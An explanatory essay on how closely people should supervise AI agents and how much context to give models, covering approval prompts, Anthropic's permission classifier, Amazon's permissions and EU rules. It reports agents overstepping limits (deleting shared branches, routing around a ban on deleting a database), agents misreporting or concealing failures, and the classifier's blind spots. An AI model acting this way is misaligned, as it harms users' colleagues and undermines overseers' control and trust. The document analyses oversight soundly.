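# Human oversight of AI systems and the amount of context given to models: two disputes and their evidence

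## What the two disputes are about

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. People who build, use and regulate agents disagree about how closely a person should supervise one. Some want a person to check each consequential action before it takes effect. Others think the person slows the work down or checks badly, and should let the agent act without approval. A second disagreement, mostly among engineers, is about how much information to put in the model's input. Some keep the input as small as the job permits, while others write detailed instructions and keep adding to them.

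The second dispute involves several technical terms. Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of one. A model's context is everything in its input when it produces its next output, including the user's request, documents, earlier messages and the results of tools it has used. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take as context. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tools and applies permissions. Permissions determine which commands may run and which of those need somebody's approval.

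Human oversight has three standard arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or correct individual outputs or actions before they take effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the work in progress, though someone may check the result.

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than today's AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields that gave the person different jobs. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person gives feedback that developers can use to train the model further. Someone who clicks "approve" in a coding agent may be doing all three at once. Mitchell and colleagues also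 note that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and to override a system's output.

### One request and two remedies

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's post about its coding agent, adapts an example from that log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and share others through a server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match a set of them, and issued a command to delete that set.

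Suppose the command has not yet run. The request was vague, the deletion cannot be undone, and the user may have meant only their local branches. What should happen next?

The harness can show the user the command and wait for them to approve or reject it. The user does not have to think about shared branches until a command is about to delete one, but they do have to read that command closely enough to see that it reaches the server. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files, so an important prompt may come after dozens of unimportant ones. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

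Somebody can instead give the model enough context to know what the user meant. Coding agents load a context file about the project, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. One sentence in that file could explain that "clean up" covers only local branches whose work has already reached the main version, and that the branches on the server belong to the whole team. The agent would then probably propose the right command, and the user could do something else. But somebody has to foresee the misunderstanding and write the sentence. After twenty misunderstandings, the file holds twenty such sentences, and the agent loads all of them even in a session that has nothing to do with branches.

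An agent can fill some of the gap by investigating, for example by looking up who last worked on each branch and when, but it can't look up what the user had in mind.

Anthropic's own answer was auto mode, in which a model called a permission classifier decides in a person's place whether an action may go ahead. Its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up" does not authorise a batch deletion on the server. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the human.

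### Where the person should stand

Andrej Karpathy has argued bluntly for taking humans out of the loop. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla, was working as an independent researcher when he gave a podcast interview on 20 March 2026. In that interview, No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he said that to get the most from current tools, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck." He recommends that the user write down an objective, a metric and the limits on what the agent may do, then start the agent and leave. His autoresearch project, in which an agent tunes the training of a small language model, works this way.

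He said the approach suits work with objective metrics that are easy to evaluate, such as code that must behave exactly as before but run faster. "If you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it," he said. He added that current models are still rough and that people who push the method too far ahead get nothing useful from it. He also said models have trouble telling what he intended and when to ask a clarifying question.

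The branch request does not meet Karpathy's condition, because no score exists for a well-tidied server and the whole difficulty is in knowing what the user intended. Citing him against approval prompts in general leaves out that condition. He is also more cautious in practice than the slogan suggests. He let an agent run the lights, heating and security cameras in his house but did not give it his email and calendar, mostly out of concern for security and privacy. By October 2026, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he had also written that when thousands of agents work together on a complex project, the volume of their output makes it harder for people to review and understand it.

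In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (2026), Kief Morris, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes a "why loop," in which people turn ideas into working software and revise the ideas, from a "how loop," which produces the code, tests and designs along the way. He argues that people will keep the why loop because they are the ones who want the result. The dispute is over how involved people should be in the how loop. If they leave it entirely, agents can produce a tangled codebase, and the agents themselves then work more slowly and more often repeat steps without making progress. If people inspect every line, they become the bottleneck, since agents write code faster than anyone can read it.

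Morris wants people to build and maintain the how loop while agents run it, which he calls being "on the loop." The phrase usually means watching a running agent and being ready to stop it. He also extends "harness" to include the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that steer the agent. In the branch case, someone in the loop refuses the deletion and corrects the command, while someone on the loop in Morris's sense changes the guidance or adds a check so that the next request to clean up produces a better command. He expects agents to take over part of that job, first by recommending changes to the harness and later by applying, without anyone's approval, those with suitable scores for risk and benefit.

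In June 2026, the software developer Jon Udell objected that the phrase "human in the loop" "cedes authority to the machines." He would rather speak of an agent in the loop, which joins a team that works as it always has. In *“Doctor, it hurts when agents create unreviewable PRs.” “Don’t do that.”*, he responds to a talk about pull requests, the proposed changes that colleagues review before the changes enter shared code. When agents submit thousands of changed lines at once, nobody can make sense of them, and the speaker proposed using more agents to do the reviewing. Udell would avoid producing such changes in the first place. He breaks the work into small testable pieces and reads the code as the agents write it, even though most of it is in Rust, a programming language he had never used before. He concedes that he does not make software at industrial scale and can't judge whether the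 gain in speed there justifies leaving people out, which limits how widely his example applies.

Simon Willison, a programmer and widely read blogger, argues that whoever submits agent-written code should review it first and be confident that it works before asking anyone else to spend time on it. Others argue from security or psychology. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) came out of the Black Hat security conference, while Mitchell and colleagues want to keep the human check and redesign agents around the people who perform it.

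### Short inputs and growing instructions

In June 2025 engineers began to replace the term "prompt engineering" with "context engineering," and two of the people who promoted the new term described it differently. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, spoke of "providing all the context for the task," while Karpathy spoke of "just the right information for the next step" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). In a passage that appears in The Decoder's *Shopify CEO and ex-OpenAI researcher agree that context engineering beats prompt engineering*, Karpathy wrote that a model with too little context lacks what it needs, and that too much context, or irrelevant material, may raise costs and reduce performance.

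The fullest argument for restraint is Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, which recommends "the smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" that makes the desired outcome likely. Its premise is context rot, the fall in a model's accuracy as its context grows, for which it offers two explanations. The first is that in a transformer, the design behind current language models, every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens produce *n*² pairwise relationships. A context of 1,000 tokens has a million of these, and one of 100,000 has ten billion. Anthropic claims that the model becomes less able to capture these relationships as their number grows. The second explanation is that training data contain more short sequences than long ones, so models get less training in connecting information across a long input.

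On this view, adding any sentence to the context has a downside, even if the sentence is true. Anthropic therefore favours letting an agent keep references, such as file paths, and load the contents when it needs them. It also warns against listing every edge case in a prompt.

In *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), Lorena Barba, an engineering professor at George Washington University, argues for writing much more down. She observes that an agent starts each session with no shared history, like a student who inherits code two years after its author has left. She wants research projects to maintain an instruction file, a test suite, an informative history of changes, an orderly folder structure and a running record of decisions with the reasons for them. Scientists have long known that they should keep such records but mostly haven't, because the work took time every day and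 the benefits came years later. Agents can now draft the records and use them in the next session. A method called Agentic Context Engineering goes further and has the model add lessons to its own instructions as it works.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Anthropic adds that "minimal does not necessarily mean short," and Claude Code itself loads the whole context file at the start of a session. Barba doesn't want to preserve the transcripts of long sessions, which she regards as full of dead ends. Both would discard raw history and keep the reasons behind a decision. They still disagree over the sentence about branches, which is true and useful perhaps once a month, but present in the input every time. Anthropic's reasoning implies that the sentence slightly hinders every other task. Barba considers it knowledge that the code can't show and that the next reader, human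 or machine, would otherwise have to guess.

### How one dispute runs into the other

A person who approves each step gives the agent information as well as permission. When a user refuses a deletion and types "only the ones on my laptop," the agent learns a fact that no file contained. Without that person, the agent must either have the fact in its context from the start or act without it. Karpathy's account of his own failures fits this. He told the No Priors podcast that when an agent does badly, he tends to suspect his instructions file or memory tool before the model. Much of what Morris calls working on the loop also involves writing context in advance.

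The length of a run also connects the two disputes. Messages and tool results accumulate in an agent's context as it works, so a long unattended run fills the window with its own history. The harness may then use compaction, replacing the earlier history with a shorter summary. Anthropic cautions that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes apparent only later. For example, a user might mention at the start that a colleague still needs one of the old branches. A summary made hours later may omit this, and if nobody is watching the run, nobody will remind the agent.

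People who want fewer human checks disagree about how much context to give models. Morris would replace line-by-line inspection with more specifications and guidance. Anthropic's permission classifier also removes a human check, but its designers deliberately limited its input to the user's messages and the agent's commands, leaving out the agent's own prose and the results of its tools. They feared that the agent's prose might sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and that tool results might contain instructions planted by an attacker. But the omission also means that if the user never named the job that an agent is trying to cancel, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

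Barba and Udell both want people to oversee agents closely, and both favour ample written context. Barba insists that verification is the one task in her workflow that nobody can delegate to an agent, and Udell keeps a searchable task history that he and his agents share. A user can instead write no context file, rely on the default approval prompts and supply each missing fact when the question comes up.

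Evidence in one dispute therefore doesn't decide the other. If long inputs lower accuracy, that counts against long instruction files but doesn't directly show whether people read what they approve. It would, however, be a drawback of replacing a person with written instructions, since those instructions make the input longer.

### The kinds of evidence

Controlled experiments are the best way to find causes. Researchers can give the same cases to people with and without an AI's advice, or the same task to a model with a short input and a long one, and attribute the difference in results to what they changed. But the conditions differ from ordinary work. A volunteer who approves commands for an hour doesn't risk losing colleagues' branches and hasn't formed habits over months of approving commands. Results from tests on models can also become outdated, because an effect measured in one generation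 of models may be smaller or absent in the next.

Usage records cover a large amount of real work and show how often people approve, interrupt or walk away. However, an approval looks the same in a log whether or not the person read the command. Users also choose when to let an agent run alone, presumably on tasks where they trust it, so a low rate of problems in unattended sessions does not show that supervision was useless. Interviews can reveal people's reasons, but people do not always notice or admit how closely they were paying attention.

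Reports of single cases, good or bad, show that something can happen. They seldom include how many similar runs ended differently, and people who report successes often have a product or reputation that benefits from them.

Anthropic's test sets for its classifier show how hard it is to get test data that is both realistic and plentiful. To measure how often the classifier would obstruct harmless work, the company used 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. For dangerous actions, it generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. That set is large, but someone had to imagine what forms the attempts would take. The company had only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, such as the branch deletion, so a single case changes any error rate by almost two percentage points. These cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards,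 so the set contains no case that everyone missed.

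## Arguments for and against a human check

A person who reviews an AI system's work can correct its mistakes, but can also change right answers to wrong ones. People who recommend human review usually have the corrections in mind. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that overseers can introduce their own inaccuracies and biases. A check reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more than they introduce, and the break-even point can be found with simple algebra.

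### When a reviewer lowers the error rate

Let *e* be the probability that the AI gives a wrong answer. When the answer is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability *c*. When the answer is right, the reviewer spoils it with probability *f*. After review, an answer can be wrong because the AI erred and the reviewer missed it, or because the AI was right and the reviewer changed it. Adding the two gives the final error rate:

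*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if this is smaller than *e*, which rearranges to:

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.5) and spoils 3% of its right answers (*f* = 0.03). If the AI gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong, the reviewer corrects 50 of them but spoils 27 of the 900 right ones, which leaves 77 errors. The error rate falls from 10% to 7.7%.

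If the same reviewer checks a better AI, one that is wrong only 2% of the time, the error rate nearly doubles. Of 1,000 answers, 20 are wrong and the reviewer corrects 10, but the reviewer also spoils about 29 of the 980 right answers, which brings the error rate to 3.9%. This reviewer lowers the error rate only if the AI's own rate is above a threshold of 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%. A better AI therefore needs a more careful reviewer. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who corrects half the errors has to spoil fewer than about one right answer in a hundred to lower the error rate.

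The calculation assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that all errors are equally bad, that the reviewer looks at every answer, and that reviewing takes no time or money. It also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, although the values here are only illustrative and correction rates in experiments differ from task to task. *c* probably falls as *e* falls, because a reviewer who has just read two hundred correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

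For a reviewer who approves everything without reading it, *c* and *f* are both zero. The review does not change the error rate, but it wastes time and leads people to believe, wrongly, that somebody checked.

Reviewing only some of the answers can leave fewer errors than reviewing all of them. Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time overall, but 12% of the time on harder questions, which make up a tenth of the total. Reviewing only the answers to those questions lowers the overall error rate to about 1.7%, while reviewing every answer raises it to 3.9%, as before. This only works if somebody can identify the harder questions in advance.

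### Rare mistakes that nobody can undo

An error rate counts a misspelt word and a deleted database as one error each. To take account of the difference, let *M* be the cost of an AI error that gets through, *S* the cost of a right answer that the reviewer spoils, and *R* the cost of carrying out one review. Review is then worthwhile when

*ecM* > (1 − *e*)*fS* + *R*

Suppose a user has asked an agent to clean up old branches and must approve the command. Refusing a harmless deletion would waste five minutes, while deleting branches that colleagues still need would waste 500 minutes, roughly a working day. If 2% of such commands are wrong, the reviewer from the earlier example saves an average of five minutes per command and loses about nine seconds to needless refusals. The check therefore saves time overall if reading the command takes less than about four minutes and fifty seconds, even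 though 2% is far below the threshold of 5.7%.

If only one command in a thousand is wrong, the average saving falls to 15 seconds. Needless refusals still take up nine of those, which leaves six seconds for reading. If the harm is irreparable, *M* may be so large that review is worthwhile at almost any error rate. But *M* is multiplied by *c*, so a reviewer who doesn't read the command offers no protection, however large *M* is.

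With approval prompts, a wrong approval typically does more harm than a wrong refusal, which mostly causes delay. But a doctor who overrides a correct diagnosis may do as much harm as one who accepts a wrong diagnosis. The original threshold then applies again, with the effort of the review added to it.

### Speed, skill and attention

The simplest objection to constant checking is that it takes too long. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* describes agents that can act on dozens of tasks a minute. At thirty a minute, a reviewer has two seconds for each. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, said in April 2026 that defence against cyberattacks had moved from being led by humans, to having a human in the loop,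 to being led by AI with human oversight. Speed matters in that field because attackers set the pace. The argument is much weaker for tasks that can wait, such as dealing with old branches.

Checking also becomes harder for a person as the machine gets better. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial processes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people who no longer do the work lose their skill at it and lose track of the process. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, operators end up least prepared to intervene when it matters most. In the formula, automation that lowers *e* can also lower *c*.

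Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that people who have to approve agents' actions repeatedly will start well, but that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He drew on the normalization of deviance, a term that the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. People take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way of working. Brandwine's example is a hospital emergency room, where a nurse responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, and eventually somebody misses a real emergency.

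Brandwine still leaves room for some human review. Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*, a Romanian report on his remarks, describes Amazon's position as keeping a human in the loop only where it is absolutely necessary. An agent that sorts documents can have more freedom, while one that can delete databases or transfer money needs much stricter limits. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which a reviewer helps most where errors are likely or serious.

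His argument rests on analogy and on experience inside one company, so it doesn't show how quickly or how far attention declines. Normalization of deviance can also weaken automated safeguards as well as human approval. A team whose agent has caused no trouble for six months may widen its permissions without much thought.

Amazon uses layered permissions instead of routine human approval. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of privilege, and the company generates narrower permissions for each task. The Next Web adds that these controls are not foolproof. Brandwine described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, keep trying to delete and recreate it. If a rule denies them permission to delete it, they look for another way to do so. He reported "dramatically better results" from telling the agent why it could not perform the action and from instructing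 it in its prompt not to disrupt production.

A few months earlier, after a series of outages, Amazon had started requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times. This doesn't contradict Brandwine, because signing off a finished change is different from approving every step an agent takes.

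Amazon disputed how much the AI contributed to the outages. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. On that account, the advice had already passed through a person before it affected the system.

### What a check does besides catching errors

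Besides correcting errors, a person who approves an action may give the agent permission that it could not get otherwise. Even if an agent can predict with 99% accuracy whether a team would agree to delete a branch, its prediction is not the team's agreement, just as a colleague who correctly guesses that the others would agree has still not asked them.

However, the team can authorise a whole class of actions in advance, such as deleting local branches, instead of approving each step. This permission covers only the actions its author thought of, and someone still has to decide about everything else.

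People also want somebody to be accountable when things go wrong. Amazon claims it can ensure this without approvals. Each of its agents has its own identity, and the logs record which employee the agent acted for. When an agent's own script brings down a service, whoever deployed the agent is responsible. IBM also wants human accountability at every stage of AI development, but warns that relying on humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering." The worry is presumably that a company can blame a named reviewer for something they had no real chance of preventing.

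Gaube and colleagues also argue that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. They say an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to notice a problem and enough control to act on it. Amazon's arrangement can fail this test too, because the employee who deployed the agent may have been asleep when it wrote the script. Holding that employee responsible gives them a reason to set careful limits beforehand, but it doesn't stop that night's outage.

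People affected by a decision have a different interest, which is to reach someone who can change it. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the organisation has to let that person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A human has to step in only when someone complains, so this takes far less work than reviewing every case. But the official who hears the complaint needs the authority to change the outcome and must do more than repeat the AI's answer. An appeal also helps little if the harm can't be undone.

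If people check so badly, another model could check instead, as Anthropic's permission classifier does. A model does not get bored, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. If the checker repeats half of the first model's errors, both are wrong on 5%. Similar training could cause this overlap, and so could a misleading document that both models read. The formula therefore depends less on the checker's general accuracy than on its accuracy in the cases the first model got wrong.

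Anthropic hides the agent's prose from the classifier, which removes one possible source of shared error but leaves another, their similar training. People can also share an agent's errors if they read only its summary of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour or concealed failures. A person is a more independent check when they look at something the agent did not write, such as the list of files that changed.

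### How oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Brandwine that repeated approval makes people worse at approving. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that current agents wear down the abilities oversight requires. They want to redesign the work so that people can do it properly.

Two biases lower *c*, the probability that a reviewer corrects an error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring bias makes people more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own.

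Working with agents adds to these biases. The user has to finish a task while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, accurate and appropriate. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, people who delegate a task lose practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it well enough to judge the result.

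Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate or train their systems. A tired overseer quickly approves a confident, fluent summary, whereas an alert one might have asked for more detail. If developers count that approval as a success, training can favour output that people approve without thinking, which makes the next check even less careful. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they treat approval as a measure of good judgement.

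The evidence for these claims is uneven. The evidence of shortcuts comes from observing developers as they oversaw coding agents, which is close to the situation in question. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that has little bearing on whether someone would notice a bad command. They present the feedback loop as a hypothesis. "Oversight degrades the overseer" also combines two kinds of damage: loss of attention after an afternoon of approvals, which rest can restore, and loss of skill, which takes practice to recover.

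Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to supervise agents while the agents run, even if the work makes people worse at supervising, because the alternatives miss too much. Developers build agents to handle situations nobody listed in advance, so testing before release can't cover every sequence of actions. Reviewing only the finished output can miss errors made along the way. However, the need for supervision doesn't show that people can do it well, so the argument depends on whether redesign works.

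Several of their measures are meant to make the overseer think before agreeing. Overseers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose whether to see it at all. Before an important approval, the interface could prompt the overseer to state what assumption the approval rests on, or offer several actions to choose from instead of one to accept or reject.

Other measures cut the number of decisions the user has to make. Developers would specify what an agent may do without approval and let software check anything that requires no judgement. The agent would complete a sensible unit of work, then show all the changes together so that the user could see how they relate.

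Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring how well people oversee. They treat falling review times with an unchanged approval rate as a warning sign. They would also plant known errors, which they call canaries, to see whether the reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 22 of 40 planted errors, *c* is about 55%, at least for the kinds of error someone thought to plant. To estimate *f* as well, an organisation would have to include work it already knows is right. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. For example, a reviewer with a target for review times can meet it by leaving the window open without reviewing the work.

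The remaining measures concern the job itself. Organisations would schedule breaks, move people between tasks, divide long runs into shifts and have people regularly do the work without AI. They would choose overseers who know the subject and do not benefit from approving the output, and would drop productivity targets that discourage careful reading. Breaks, rotations and audits are practical because they don't rely on overseers noticing their own exhaustion.

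All of this takes time and money. Friction raises *R*, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge initial evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A company that bought agents to save labour may not want to spend the savings on shifts and practice days. The list is also largely a proposal. Much of it draws on earlier research into automation and human-computer interaction, but Mitchell and colleagues call for studies of how such measures perform with agents.

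The paper responds to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. That shows the new task is harder, but not that people can't learn it, which only long-term studies of users could settle. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. The paper partly agrees, but points out that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor the reader, and that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper answers that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human approval is unreliable if the approvals are careless.

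The proposals from Mitchell and colleagues overlap a good deal with Amazon's. Both would drop routine approvals and limit what an agent can do without approval. They differ more about the human overseer. Amazon makes this person answerable for the agent, while Mitchell and colleagues also want to keep them alert and skilled enough to judge what it does.

Gaube and colleagues offer a way to divide oversight among several people. In one of their examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report about a particular patient. A system designer watches for a decline in accuracy over many cases and retrains the system, and a compliance officer can use patient reports to order retraining. The designer and compliance officer can't protect that patient from a wrong report, but they can see patterns that nobody would notice by reading reports one at a time.

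### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

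Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene, and doesn't generally require them to approve each output. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although the law allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically do everything expected of them at each decision. The reference to automation bias is a good example, because a person can know about the bias and still have it.

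No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it without changing its wording. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The regulation's preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

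The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for certain products if the safety legislation for those products already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products. Machinery moves to a separate regime, and the Commission has to write corresponding requirements into it.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A recruitment system first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold unchanged for years without meeting Article 14. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a design change. Annex III does not list ordinary software development, so Article 14 would not normally cover a coding agent that requests approval to delete a few branches.

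## Experiments on people correcting AI judgements

Most experiments on human review compare three scores on the same items: people alone, the AI alone, and people who have seen the AI's answer. Suppose the task is to spot forged invoices. People alone get 60% right, the AI gets 80%, and people who see the AI's answer get 75%. Seeing the AI's answer improved people's score by 15 points, but their review made the result five points worse than the AI's own.

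The relevant comparison depends on the choice being made. If the law requires a person to make the decision, it is enough to know whether the AI helps that person. If a company is considering removing the person, it needs to know whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This requires that the two make different mistakes and that there be some way to tell, case by case, whose answer to use.

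### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size compares a human-AI combination with a baseline.

The experiments measured different things on different scales, so the raw scores can't simply be averaged. Vaccaro and colleagues converted them to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

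*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for bias. If the scores on some test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points below the baseline.

On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (*g* = +0.64). The +0.64 may be too high, because statistical checks suggested that studies in which AI helps people are more likely to be published. The same checks found no sign of publication bias in the −0.23.

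The results behind this average varied widely, depending largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments in the collection, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another, although the AI was equally accurate on both. Participants detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction. The AI alone was right 73% of the time. In classifying bird pictures, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants. By the earlier reviewer formula, people spoiled four more answers than they corrected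 in every 100 hotel reviews, and corrected 17 more than they spoiled in every 100 bird pictures.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This seems plausible for the hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance and so had little basis for overruling the AI. But it is a hypothesis, and the tasks differed in other ways besides how good people were at them.

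The average effect also differed by type of task. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, where the average was −0.27. The average was +0.19 for tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. That gain might be zero, since there were only 34 effect sizes for these tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Approving or refusing an agent's action is a choice between fixed options, so the −0.27 figure is more relevant to oversight.

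Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. This weakens the hope that better explanations alone will make people good overseers. Vaccaro and colleagues think it is more promising to give people and AI the parts of a task that each does best, but only three of the experiments assigned separate parts in advance, and their results were inconclusive.

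The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's agents. But if the pattern holds, adding a person should lower the score on more tasks as AI improves.

### Whether people could learn to do better

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), who re-examined the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 items in a single session, without practice and without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 studies included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each item.

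The average *g* relative to the better of the person and the AI was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is credibly different from zero. The gap between feedback and no feedback was larger when the AI's answers came with explanations (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the outcomes how reliable the AI is.

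The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The +0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies compared participants who were given feedback with participants who weren't, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. However, the direction of the results stayed the same when Vaccaro and colleagues accounted for the other study characteristics they had considered.

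People can also learn to defer to the AI. In three studies with data on individual items, Berger and colleagues found that participants increasingly sided with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. This brings the combined score closer to the AI's, but a person who always copies the AI can't score higher than the AI does.

People who oversee agents often lack this kind of feedback. They may learn only weeks later that a deletion they approved was harmful, and they may never find out whether a command they refused was harmless. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring overseers with planted errors, which could also serve as practice if the overseers learn the results.

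### A gain of four questions

Two studies from 2026 looked for complementarity with newer models. Rishub Jain led both projects, and several other researchers worked on both, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to questions about science, facts and long texts, and about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a transcript. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's answer. The human answer was the majority answer of three people. On the 952 test questions, the AI's answer was right 68.9% of the time and the human answer 49.9%.

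In the main comparison, people did not see the AI's answer. A program chose between their answer and the AI's based on how confident each side was. The best rules scored 69.3%, which was 0.4 percentage points higher than the AI alone, or four more questions out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result doesn't establish a real gain.

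A larger gain was possible, because people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the items, and a perfect chooser would have picked the human answer on all of them. The program could not identify these items because the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the transcripts about suspicious behaviour, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

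People and the AI did notice different things in those transcripts. In one set, only people caught an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address. Only the AI caught suspicious links disguised as educational resources. An earlier fact-checking study, whose figures Xu and colleagues cite, found a somewhat larger gain from combining answers, with 89.3% for the combination, 87.7% for the AI and 80.6% for people.

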